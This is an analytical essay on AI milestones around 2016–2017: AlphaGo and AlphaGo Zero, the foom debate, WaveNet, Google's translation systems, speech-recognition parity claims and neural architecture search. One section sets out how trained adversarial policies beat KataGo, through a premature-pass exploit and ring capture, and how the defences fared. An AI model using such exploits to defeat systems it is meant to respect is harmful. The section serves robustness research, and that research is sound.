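| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A | +0.10 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.30 | B | +0.20 | +1 | +0.60 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.75 | B | +0.10 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.175 | B | | | |

In step 3 the program had already examined B once, so it went one move deeper and applied the same rule from the opponent's side to choose a likely reply. After thousands of these steps, it played the move it had tried most often. Move C keeps a score of 0.01 in this example, so the program ignores it until both of the others score lower. In the full formula the second term also grows slowly with the total number of steps, so the program eventually tries even an unlikely move.

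The version of AlphaGo in the 2016 paper set P, the prior probability of each move, with the network trained to imitate people, although the network trained further by self-play was the stronger player. The team found that the imitation network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of moves. Self-play therefore influenced the search only through the value network. Goodfellow's account, in which AlphaGo learned to predict experts and then surpassed them by practice, is a fair summary, but the human games and the search contributed more than it suggests.

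### The games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games. They also played five informal games with less time per move, and Fan Hui won two of them. Newspapers mostly left out the informal games. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed this out the day before the Lee Sedol match in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute.

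Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles and was a much stronger player than Fan Hui. AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing only the fourth game.

Move 37 of the second game, a "shoulder hit" by AlphaGo on the right side of the board, stunned many professionals. According to a Manning textbook on Go programming, a commentator took the stone off his demonstration board and looked around as if to check that he had placed it correctly. Lee thought for 12 minutes before he replied. David Silver, who led the project, later said that AlphaGo's network had estimated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human would play the move. The search had therefore chosen a move that the network trained to imitate people rated as very unlikely, and that human experts at first suspected was an error. It is much harder to show that the move won the game, since nobody can replay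 the game against Lee without it.

Lee was behind in the fourth game when he played an unexpected move in the centre, move 78. AlphaGo replied poorly and lost. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. In June Aja Huang of DeepMind told an audience in the Netherlands that the team had fixed the fault and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly and keep its lead. By his account, the move worked only because it exposed a weakness in the program.

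AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game undermined at least one confident interpretation of its play. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, had posted an essay after the second game, which the Future of Life Institute republished (Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*). AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so it could be far ahead on a board that looked even to professionals. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who thought they saw AlphaGo make a mistake should assume the mistake was their own. After the loss, he added a note that it had "at least partially invalidated" the essay and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". He had expected machines to pass quickly through the stage at which a person can still find and exploit their flaws, but now suspected that this stage was wider.

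### Self-play and the GAN contest

In the 2017 interview with Conn, Richard Mallah said that AlphaGo's practice against itself was similar in a way to a GAN, and Goodfellow agreed that both improve through "this same process of playing a game against another AI". In both cases the opponent improves along with the learner, so the task never stays far too hard or far too easy for long.

The rules of Go determine who won a game, so AlphaGo's wins in self-play were real wins, even against a weak opponent. A GAN's generator is evaluated by the discriminator, another network that is still learning and may be mistaken when it classifies an output as real. AlphaGo also had a network that estimated who would win, the value network, but it was trained on the results of finished games. A GAN has no equivalent to those results, only a stock of real pictures, which also limits what it can achieve. Self-play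 in Go has no such limit short of perfect play.

Self-play and GAN training share a weakness. A player that trains only against its current opponent can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, at which no opponent can exploit the player, but real training doesn't meet the conditions for these proofs or for the 2014 proof for GANs.

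### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Go programs had improved for years before AlphaGo (*Computer Go*). Zen, a leading program, reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011. In 2012 it beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a head start of four stones, and in 2013 another program, Crazy Stone, beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with the same head start. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a strong amateur, Franz-Jozef Dickhut, on even terms. It won the first game but lost the match. In 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional 5–0 with no head start.

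After the Fan Hui match, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected this to take another decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had made such a prediction. Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that others had disagreed with Coulom well before the match. Michael Bowling, who had built the program that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in playing strength and arrived at a date four years away, which was only a year too early. But the trend then slowed, so a forecaster who extended it in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

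Brundage's main argument was about computing power. He used Elo ratings, in which a gap of d points means that the stronger player should score

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

or 76% for a gap of 200. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on many sizes of machine. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor it rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no higher than the newest version of Zen. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. Between the smallest and largest machines, its rating rose from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength, with the same algorithm. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while one or two people at Facebook had built darkforest, a program that had gained two or three dan ranks in the months before. Brundage therefore thought that people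 should be somewhat less surprised by AlphaGo, though he still found it impressive.

He also extrapolated the relation between graphics processors and rating from 2 seconds of thinking per move to about 5 minutes, close to match conditions. This gave a rating of about 3500, Lee's level, before counting any improvement in the program since October. He made this sound forecast the day before the match, but warned that the returns to hardware might diminish.

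Brundage's adjustment concerns how much of AlphaGo's gain came from its algorithm, but people were worried about how quickly the program had improved. If most of the gain came from hardware and staff, the algorithm was a smaller advance, but the best Go program in the world still became much stronger within a few months. A forecaster who extrapolated from the results of small teams using small machines would have missed that improvement. Brundage accepted something close to this, and asked forecasters to state how much effort, data and hardware they assume. He also could not compare AlphaGo with its rivals on equal hardware, because no one had run them that way, so the size of the algorithmic gain remained unknown.

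Yudkowsky argued the opposite from the same facts. In a passage reproduced on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he conceded that AlphaGo contained very little new AI technology, but pointed out that it still broke the trend in Go performance. On this view, ability can jump even when ideas accumulate smoothly. A good question raised on the page in response is whether the program's ability also jumped inside DeepMind, or whether outsiders saw a jump only because they saw the program twice.

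AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. If programs had been improving by 50 points a year and a new one gained 300 points at once, that would be a six-year jump. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, with around five verified cases. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found none that large in chess between 1984 and 2018, and one notable jump of four years, in 2008.

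AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go with a single method. Under the heading "Awesome AlphaZero", AI Impacts considered the argument that if AlphaZero was a large jump, similar technologies may produce more of them. The argument requires that people had already been trying to make one system better at several games, since a first attempt at anything looks like a jump. AI Impacts had not investigated whether they had, and objected that one jump among many lines of AI research would not make jumps elsewhere much more likely. It did say that a confirmed case would raise its estimate, partly because it would suggest that people who expected sudden progress had been right for reasons they could not put into words.

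The answer also depends on where one starts counting. Yudkowsky joked in 2016 that programs had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measured the whole human range and found that programs took at least 30 years to cross it. They had passed beginner level by 1987 and were clearly superhuman in 2017. The two claims can both be true because the best professionals occupy a narrow band at the top of the range, so a program that improves at even a moderate rate will pass through that band much faster than through the amateur levels.

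### AlphaGo Zero and the argument over it

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It had one network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. It began with random play and chose its moves by tree search in each game against itself. Training then adjusted the move probabilities to match how often the search had tried each move, and the estimate of the winner to match the game's result. If the search had tried move A 300 times and move B 700 times, the target probabilities were 0.3 and 0.7. Because search improves on the network's initial move probabilities, learning to predict the search's results makes the network stronger, which also makes the next search stronger.

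DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it also surpassed Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo Zero played on four of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs), whereas the Lee version had used 48 and the Fan Hui version had used 176 graphics processors. Brundage had written in 2016 that success from self-play alone should raise people's estimate of how general these methods were. The result also weakens the hardware explanation, since the program became much stronger while playing on fewer chips. However, the three days of training took about 4.9 million games, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

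Yudkowsky took the result as evidence in a debate he had been having since 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed over "foom", the possibility of a single AI system gaining ability so fast that it outstripped the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky described Hanson as expecting AI to depend on much accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which different firms would build and trade, so that no one project could get far ahead. But one laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero from a few simple parts, and it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Go programs had also gone from never having beaten a professional to far surpassing professionals in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against it.

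Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that outperforms people at a particular task, and that computer science had long had such tools, for example for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most useful software combines many of these tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of a system that could do most of the work in an economy. The year before, he had compared the breadth of a Go program to that of an ordinary software product, where one small team sometimes makes a large advance. He compared the breadth of a general AI to that of a nation's economy, where no single innovation matters so much. He asked Yudkowsky's side for a dataset of software projects that would show AI advances to be both larger and more general than others.

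Yudkowsky is more convincing about human knowledge. Centuries of study had seemed a plausible reason to expect slow progress in Go, but that knowledge turned out to be dispensable. Hanson is right that this provides little evidence about tasks without a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, but answered that people still needed centuries to learn it. That is a fair point about speed. It doesn't show whether a program could learn to practise medicine or run a company by competing against copies of itself, and neither man offered evidence on that.

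### Trained adversaries that beat superhuman programs

Both men assumed that Go programs were now far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) qualified that assumption in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for its move choices in any position and use the answers in its own search. This is like training a GAN's generator against a frozen discriminator.

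Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

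So they trained another adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

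A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned its attack. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS in more than 90% of games, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have since used the same attack on several other leading programs. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not test the attack on it, but Wang and colleagues cite work by Timbers and colleagues in which a trained adversary won 65% of games against a private copy of AlphaZero that used search.

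KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning, but it recovered with more training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence over a longer period and tried two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in case the flaw came from the way convolutional networks process small patches. For each row of the table, the researchers trained the adversary against the version of the program listed in that row.

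| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some variant of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that made the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no reason. An adversary using it won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

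The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and defending against any one known attack took little computation. But learning to handle one kind of ring did not help KataGo with slightly different ones, although a person who has understood the danger once can avoid them all. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with the same habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. Researchers had known of adversarial examples in image recognition for years, but many hoped that a program trained by constant competition would be harder to fool.

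### What five games and a rating curve can establish

If two players are equally strong, a given one will win at least four of five games with probability 6/32, or almost 19%. By themselves, AlphaGo's four wins in five games are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true winning rate anywhere from 28% to 99.5%. That range runs from about 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to more than 900 points stronger. The match showed that a program could beat one of the best players in the world under tournament conditions, which many people had doubted a few months earlier. Only the later results, above all the 100–0 score against the version that had beaten Lee, made it clear that programs were better on average.

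Grace's date for superhuman play depends on combining such results. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, so if that version would have won more than 11% of its games against him, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half. This reasoning assumes, as every rating curve does, that strength is a single number. That assumption works reasonably well for players who are all trying to play good Go. But an adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, so the Elo formula would place it about 600 points higher. KataGo beats every human professional and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

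## Speech and translation systems compared with people

Speech and translation have no rule that decides a winner, so researchers in 2016 compared programs with people by asking listeners and bilingual readers to rate the output, or by counting the words a program got wrong when transcribing a recording. The results depended heavily on which sentences the researchers chose and which people they used for comparison.

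### How WaveNet produces speech

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the shape of a sound wave, with at least 16,000 numbers per second for good-quality speech. Most speech synthesisers before 2016 produced these numbers indirectly. Concatenative systems joined short pieces of recorded speech. Parametric systems predicted a few values describing the voice every 5 milliseconds, and a separate program turned those values into sound. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) trained a network to generate the wave itself, one number at a time.

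WaveNet is an autoregressive model that generates audio one sample at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every value the next sample could take. The program draws one value using these probabilities and feeds it back into the network before the next step. Because it picks one value instead of averaging them all, it avoids the kind of blurring that squared error causes in images.

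Audio files usually store each number in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. The team reduced these to 256 after rescaling each number x, which lies between −1 and 1, with the formula

f(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln 256.

A value of 0.01 becomes about 0.23, so quiet sounds get far more of the 256 levels than they would on an even scale.

WaveNet needs a long stretch of earlier sound to predict the next value well, so it uses dilated convolutions, which skip inputs. Units in the first layer combine two neighbouring numbers, units in the second combine outputs two places apart, and units in the third combine outputs four places apart. The gap keeps doubling until it reaches 512 in the tenth layer, so ten layers cover 1,024 numbers, or 64 milliseconds. If units in every layer combined two neighbouring inputs, each extra layer would add only one number, and the same coverage would take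 1,023 layers. After the tenth layer, the network repeats the pattern. The text-to-speech version covered 240 milliseconds.

To speak a given sentence, WaveNet also receives features of the text, such as the current speech sound and the stressed syllables, and a pitch curve from a separate model. Without the pitch curve, it sometimes stressed the wrong words, because the 240 milliseconds of audio it works from is too short to capture how pitch changes over a sentence. When given no text at all, it produced a smooth stream of invented words, with the sounds of breathing and mouth movements.

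### What listeners thought of it

Van den Oord's team synthesised 100 sentences that were not in the training data and asked paid native speakers to rate how natural each clip sounded, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Eight people rated each clip, and the team discarded ratings from people without headphones, roughly 40% of the total.

| Speech | US English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric system | 3.67 | 3.79 |
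| Concatenative system | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Recorded human speech | 4.55 | 4.21 |

The gap between the best synthesiser and a real voice shrank from 0.69 to 0.34 in English (51%) and from 0.42 to 0.13 in Mandarin (69%). The comparison with the older systems was fair because the team built all of them from the same recordings.

The Mandarin percentage is uncertain because the remaining gap of 0.13 is not much larger than the margins of error on the two scores, which were 0.085 and 0.071. When listeners compared WaveNet with the parametric system in Mandarin, 29% preferred WaveNet, 13% preferred the parametric system and 58% had no preference. In English, 49% preferred WaveNet and 20% preferred the concatenative system. The published pairings did not include a human recording, so they don't show how often listeners would have picked the real voice.

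### Making WaveNet fast enough to use

Training WaveNet was fairly quick, because the whole recording is available and the network can make all its predictions at once. It generated speech slowly because each value depends on the ones before it, and Goodfellow told Conn he believed it took two minutes to produce one second of audio. He expected another kind of generative model, perhaps a GAN or a variational autoencoder, to produce the whole waveform at once within a year or two.

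It took about eight months. In October, DeepMind (2017) announced a version that was 1,000 times faster and needed 50 milliseconds to generate one second of speech. At that ratio, the original would have needed about 50 seconds, not two minutes, yet DeepMind later wrote that early versions had taken hours. The three slower figures may refer to different versions or machines, but all are far too slow for a conversation.

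The solution was distillation, the same teacher-and-student method that researchers later used to speed up diffusion models. The student network starts from a list of random numbers u, one for each audio value. As *Improving the expressiveness of neural vocoding with non-affine Normalizing Flows* (2021) describes it, the student scales and shifts each one:

x_t = α_t × u_t + β_t.

The scale α_t and the shift β_t depend on the earlier random numbers and on features of the desired speech, but not on earlier audio. All the random numbers are available from the start, so the student can compute every x_t at the same time. The student applies several of these steps in a row to turn noise into speech.

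The original WaveNet acts as the teacher. It can't generate quickly, but it can quickly compute the probability of a waveform that the student has already finished. *Parallel WaveNet* (2017) gives the student's loss as

KL(P_S‖P_T) = H(P_S, P_T) − H(P_S),

where P_S is the student's distribution and P_T the teacher's. The first term is small when the teacher gives the student's output a high probability. The second term is the entropy of the student's output, which measures its variety. Without it, the student could do best by producing only the waveform that the teacher rates most probable, much like a GAN generator in mode collapse.

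The student ran more than 20 times faster than real time. Its developers reported no significant loss of quality, and Google used it in its voice assistant. Goodfellow was right about the timing, but the method was neither of the two he had suggested. GANs did help later, when Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019) added a GAN loss to the student's training in *Probability Density Distillation with Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Quality Parallel Waveform Generation*. They reported that this produced more natural speech than conventional distillation or the WaveNet teacher.

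### How Google's translation system worked

Google's earlier, phrase-based translation system used statistics to translate short sequences of words. Engineers had to design many separate parts for such systems, but the systems also learned from translated texts, so Goodfellow was only partly right when he described them to Conn as software that people had written by hand from their ideas about language. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, replaced the separate parts with one network trained on pairs of sentences.

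The system, GNMT, splits rare words into pieces, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of about 32,000 pieces can then cover any text. An eight-layer encoder turns each piece of the source sentence into a list of numbers representing the piece and its context. The encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. Its first layer processes the sentence in both directions, because the information needed to translate a word may come before or after it.

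An eight-layer decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time, and an attention network selects the relevant parts of the source at each step. The attention network gives every source piece a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s).

If a source sentence has three pieces with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder receives a weighted average of the encoder's lists using these weights, so here it gets mostly information about the first piece. It combines this with the translation so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece.

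Always taking the most probable next piece can lead to a poor sentence, so the program keeps several partial translations, typically 8 to 12, and extends the best ones. Each added piece multiplies the total probability by a number below one, which favours short translations. Wu's team therefore adjusted the scores for length and penalised translations if the program had given little attention to part of the source. On one English–French set, the two corrections raised the BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, from 30.3 to 31.4.

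### How close the translations came to human ones

Wu's team took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six translation directions. People fluent in both languages saw the phrase-based, neural and human translations side by side and rated each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Human | GNMT | Phrase-based | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
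| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

The last column is GNMT's gain over the old system divided by the human translators' lead over it. These values support Goodfellow's remark that GNMT moved a little more than halfway to human scores, though in two translation directions it moved much further. Wu and colleagues also describe the result as a reduction of about 60% in translation errors, but that figure appears to come from the same ratings rather than a count of errors.

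The percentages don't reflect how much the starting points differed between language pairs. GNMT still scored 0.373 points below the human translators from Chinese to English, a larger gap than the old phrase-based system's 0.358 points from French to English.

The human translations averaged only about 5 out of 6. Wu and colleagues suspected that some raters had not fully understood the sentences and that the translators varied in skill. Wu and colleagues also disagreed with some of the ratings in a separate English–French test. One source sentence described a dog walker spotting a woman trapped in a quarry. The phrase-based translation had a grammatical mistake and changed the meaning, but it got 6 points, while the human translation got 5. GNMT mistranslated the dog walker as a dog sled and got 2. In another source sentence, recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors, but GNMT produced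 fluent French in which the events had attracted them.

The same test showed why the team needed human raters. Further training with reinforcement learning, using a reward related to BLEU, raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The raters scored only 500 sentences, so they might have missed a small improvement, but the team left this training out of the system it tested on Google's own data.

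### Translating between languages never paired in training

The original GNMT used one network per language direction. In November 2016, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues described a related but separate system in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They trained a single network on several directions at once, and the only change they needed was a marker at the start of each source sentence to indicate the target language.

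This allowed zero-shot translation, which is translation between two languages that were never paired in the network's training data. One of their networks learned from Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples, in both directions, and then translated Portuguese into Spanish. The table compares it with other methods.

| Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based, through English | 28.99 |
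| Neural, through English | 30.91 |
| Neural, trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Zero-shot | 24.75 |
| Zero-shot network after some Portuguese–Spanish training | 31.77 |

The zero-shot translation score of 24.75 surprised the researchers, who had expected the method not to work at all. It was still lower than the score for translating into English and then into Spanish, even with the old phrase-based system. For Spanish and Japanese, which are unrelated, the zero-shot score was 9.14, compared with 18.00 for translation through English.

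Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the network had developed an interlingua, a shared way of representing meaning across languages. They took 74 sentences that each existed in English, Japanese and Korean, translated them in all six directions, and plotted the weighted averages that the attention network sent to the decoder. The points clustered by meaning, regardless of language. In the network trained on Portuguese, English and Spanish, however, many zero-shot translations formed a separate cluster, and these tended to have lower BLEU scores. Across that network's zero-shot translations, the correlation between quality and distance from the ordinary translation of the same sentence was −0.42.

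Johnson's group wrote in the abstract that its analysis "hints at a universal interlingua representation", but stated more firmly in the conclusion that the models learn "a form of" one. Two months later, Goodfellow told Conn that GNMT had developed an interlingua that was "essentially a new language". He said that a sentence produced almost the same neural activity whether it was in English or French, and that the system could then decode this activity into any of its languages. Mallah went further and took the result to show that deep learning could build models of the world detailed enough to "express what we can think".

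The experiments support a much weaker claim. Zero-shot translation between Spanish and Japanese scored only half as high as ordinary translation. The scores should have been close if the network had encoded meaning almost identically in every language and could decode it equally well into any of them. Plots of clusters show that sentences with the same meaning end up near each other, but this falls far short of showing that the network represents everything a person could think.

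Goodfellow also said that the system became "a lot better" when Google applied it to many languages, and took this as a reason to expect general-purpose agents to work. When Johnson and colleagues combined several source languages with English as the only target, scores rose by 0.05 to 1.27 BLEU points. But when they combined twelve translation directions in one network, the average score fell by 2.5% to 5.6%, depending on the network's size. The combined network was much smaller than the twelve separate ones together, though, and the paper reports that languages with little data gained significantly. The results are a good argument for combining languages to save computation, but only weak support for the idea that generality improves performance in all cases.

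### Microsoft's claim of human parity in speech recognition

In October 2016, Microsoft claimed that its system transcribed telephone conversations as well as people did. Neither Google paper claimed that machines had matched people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used a standard test from 2000 with two parts. In the Switchboard part, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

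The measure was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In the version of the paper revised in February 2017, Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, against 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. Each part of the test has about 21,000 words, so the system made about 21 fewer errors than the transcribers on Switchboard.

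To measure human error rates, Microsoft added the recordings to the weekly batch it sent to a commercial transcription firm, without saying they were a test. One person transcribed each recording and another checked it. The result is a reasonable measure of ordinary professional work. Researchers had often cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong's team traced that number to a "personal communication" with no clear source behind it. Human error rates also depend a great deal on how much time transcribers get. In earlier work the team cited, which used a different test, very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% and quick ones 9.6%.

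### What happened under wider tests

IBM, a competitor in speech recognition, measured the human error rate again a few months later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers work through the same test, listening to the audio three or four times. A senior transcriber then checked the results.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
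|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's first, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| IBM's second, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's third, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

All three of IBM's transcribers beat Microsoft's system on both parts of the test once the senior transcriber had checked their work. On CallHome, even their unchecked transcripts were clearly better, with error rates of 6.9% to 8.7%. IBM had a commercial reason to doubt Microsoft's claim of human parity, but the new baseline also meant that IBM's own record-breaking system had not reached parity.

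Saon and colleagues found that 36 of Switchboard's 40 test speakers also appear in the training data, which is a problem because a network can memorise how a person speaks. Nearly all the training conversations were also between strangers, which makes CallHome a better test of how a system handles unfamiliar speech. Saon's team called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". IBM's system was 3.5 points behind the best transcriber there, compared with 0.4 points on Switchboard.

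Something similar happened in translation in 2018, when Microsoft researchers claimed parity with professional translators on Chinese news translated into English. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested the claim by showing raters either single sentences or whole documents. Raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents. A mistranslation of an ambiguous word can look fine until the reader sees the next sentence. Google's raters in 2016 had seen only isolated, fairly simple sentences, and Wu and colleagues left longer texts and harder cases to future work.

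By 2025, test designers had responded to much of this criticism. The organisers of WMT, the yearly translation competition that supplied Google's public test sets, deliberately chose difficult texts and provided whole documents. They subtitled their 2025 overview "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and they tested general-purpose language models as well as dedicated translation systems. In speech recognition, the Open ASR Leaderboard compared more than 60 systems on 11 datasets that year. It ranks the systems only against one another, so it does not show whether any has reached human parity.

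## Automated design, learning from few examples, and agents for many games

WaveNet could only produce sound and GNMT could only translate, and people had designed each network for that job. In the January 2017 interview with Conn, Goodfellow and Mallah also picked out work that seemed to point beyond such specialised systems: Google Brain's automated network design, DeepMind's one-shot learning and OpenAI's Universe. Mallah was excited that systems were becoming more general, though slightly worried by how quickly this was happening.

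### A network that designs networks

Anyone who builds a convolutional network has to decide how many layers it should have, how large a patch of the picture each filter covers, and which layers feed into which. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network, the controller, to make most of these decisions. Their search for a network to label CIFAR-10 pictures repeated four steps:

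1. The controller chooses the first layer's settings one at a time (filter height, filter width, number of filters), then does the same for each later layer. It also chooses which earlier layers each layer takes input from.
2. The program builds this "child" network and trains it on 45,000 pictures, going through them 50 times.
3. It measures the child's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures. The cube of that accuracy is the reward.
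4. It adjusts the controller's weights so that the choices behind good children become more likely.

With four options for each of the three settings, a layer has 64 possible versions, and 15 layers have 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, before counting the connections. Backpropagation can't carry the accuracy back to the controller, because its choices are separate options with nothing in between, the same obstacle that kept GANs from producing words. Zoph and Le therefore used reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaGo's policy network on wins and losses. For every choice a that went into a child, the controller's weights move in the direction

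(R − b) × ∇ log P(a),

where R is the child's reward, b is a running average of earlier results, and P(a) is the probability that the controller gave to that choice. Suppose b is 0.80. A child with 95% accuracy earns 0.95³, or 0.857, so all its choices become more likely. A child with 92% accuracy earns 0.779, so all its choices become less likely, including any good ones. The value of a particular choice emerges only over many children.

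The method therefore needs a lot of computation. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 child networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, reports that the work took two weeks. That comes to 11,200 processor-days.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, basic version | 15 | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| Search, also choosing how far filters move at each step | 20 | 2.5 million | 6.01% |
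| Search, with two layers that shrink the picture | 39 | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| The same network with 40 more filters in every layer | 39 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, designed by people | 100 | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, designed by people | 190 | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

Zoph and Le wrote that their method, "starting from scratch", could rival the best human design. Their network with a 3.65% error rate beat the older DenseNet by 0.09 points, or nine pictures in a test set of 10,000, and the statistical error on each rate is about 0.19 points. The newer DenseNet did better than both, although Zoph and Le considered that comparison inexact because the newer DenseNet saved parameters with a kind of layer they had not used. People also did some of the design work by fixing the positions of the two shrinking layers and grouping the other layers into blocks of three. The last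 improvement, from 4.47% to 3.65%, came from adding 40 filters to every layer after the search finished.

The results on language were stronger. Here the controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula that a recurrent network applies at each word. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Zoph and Le then put the cell into GNMT without retuning anything else, and English–German translation improved by 0.5 BLEU points. The gain was small, but the search had never involved translation, so the cell was useful beyond the benchmark used to select it. The controller also found better cells than random search did. However, it had only two ways of combining numbers and four functions to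 apply to the result, and the first few steps of its cell looked much like those of the LSTM, the standard cell that people had designed.

Mallah told Conn that automated design had produced architectures "superior to the architecture designed by humans for certain types of problems". That was true for the Penn Treebank but doubtful for CIFAR-10. Neither result showed that a network could do research, since people had posed the problem, defined the options it could choose from and chosen the reward.

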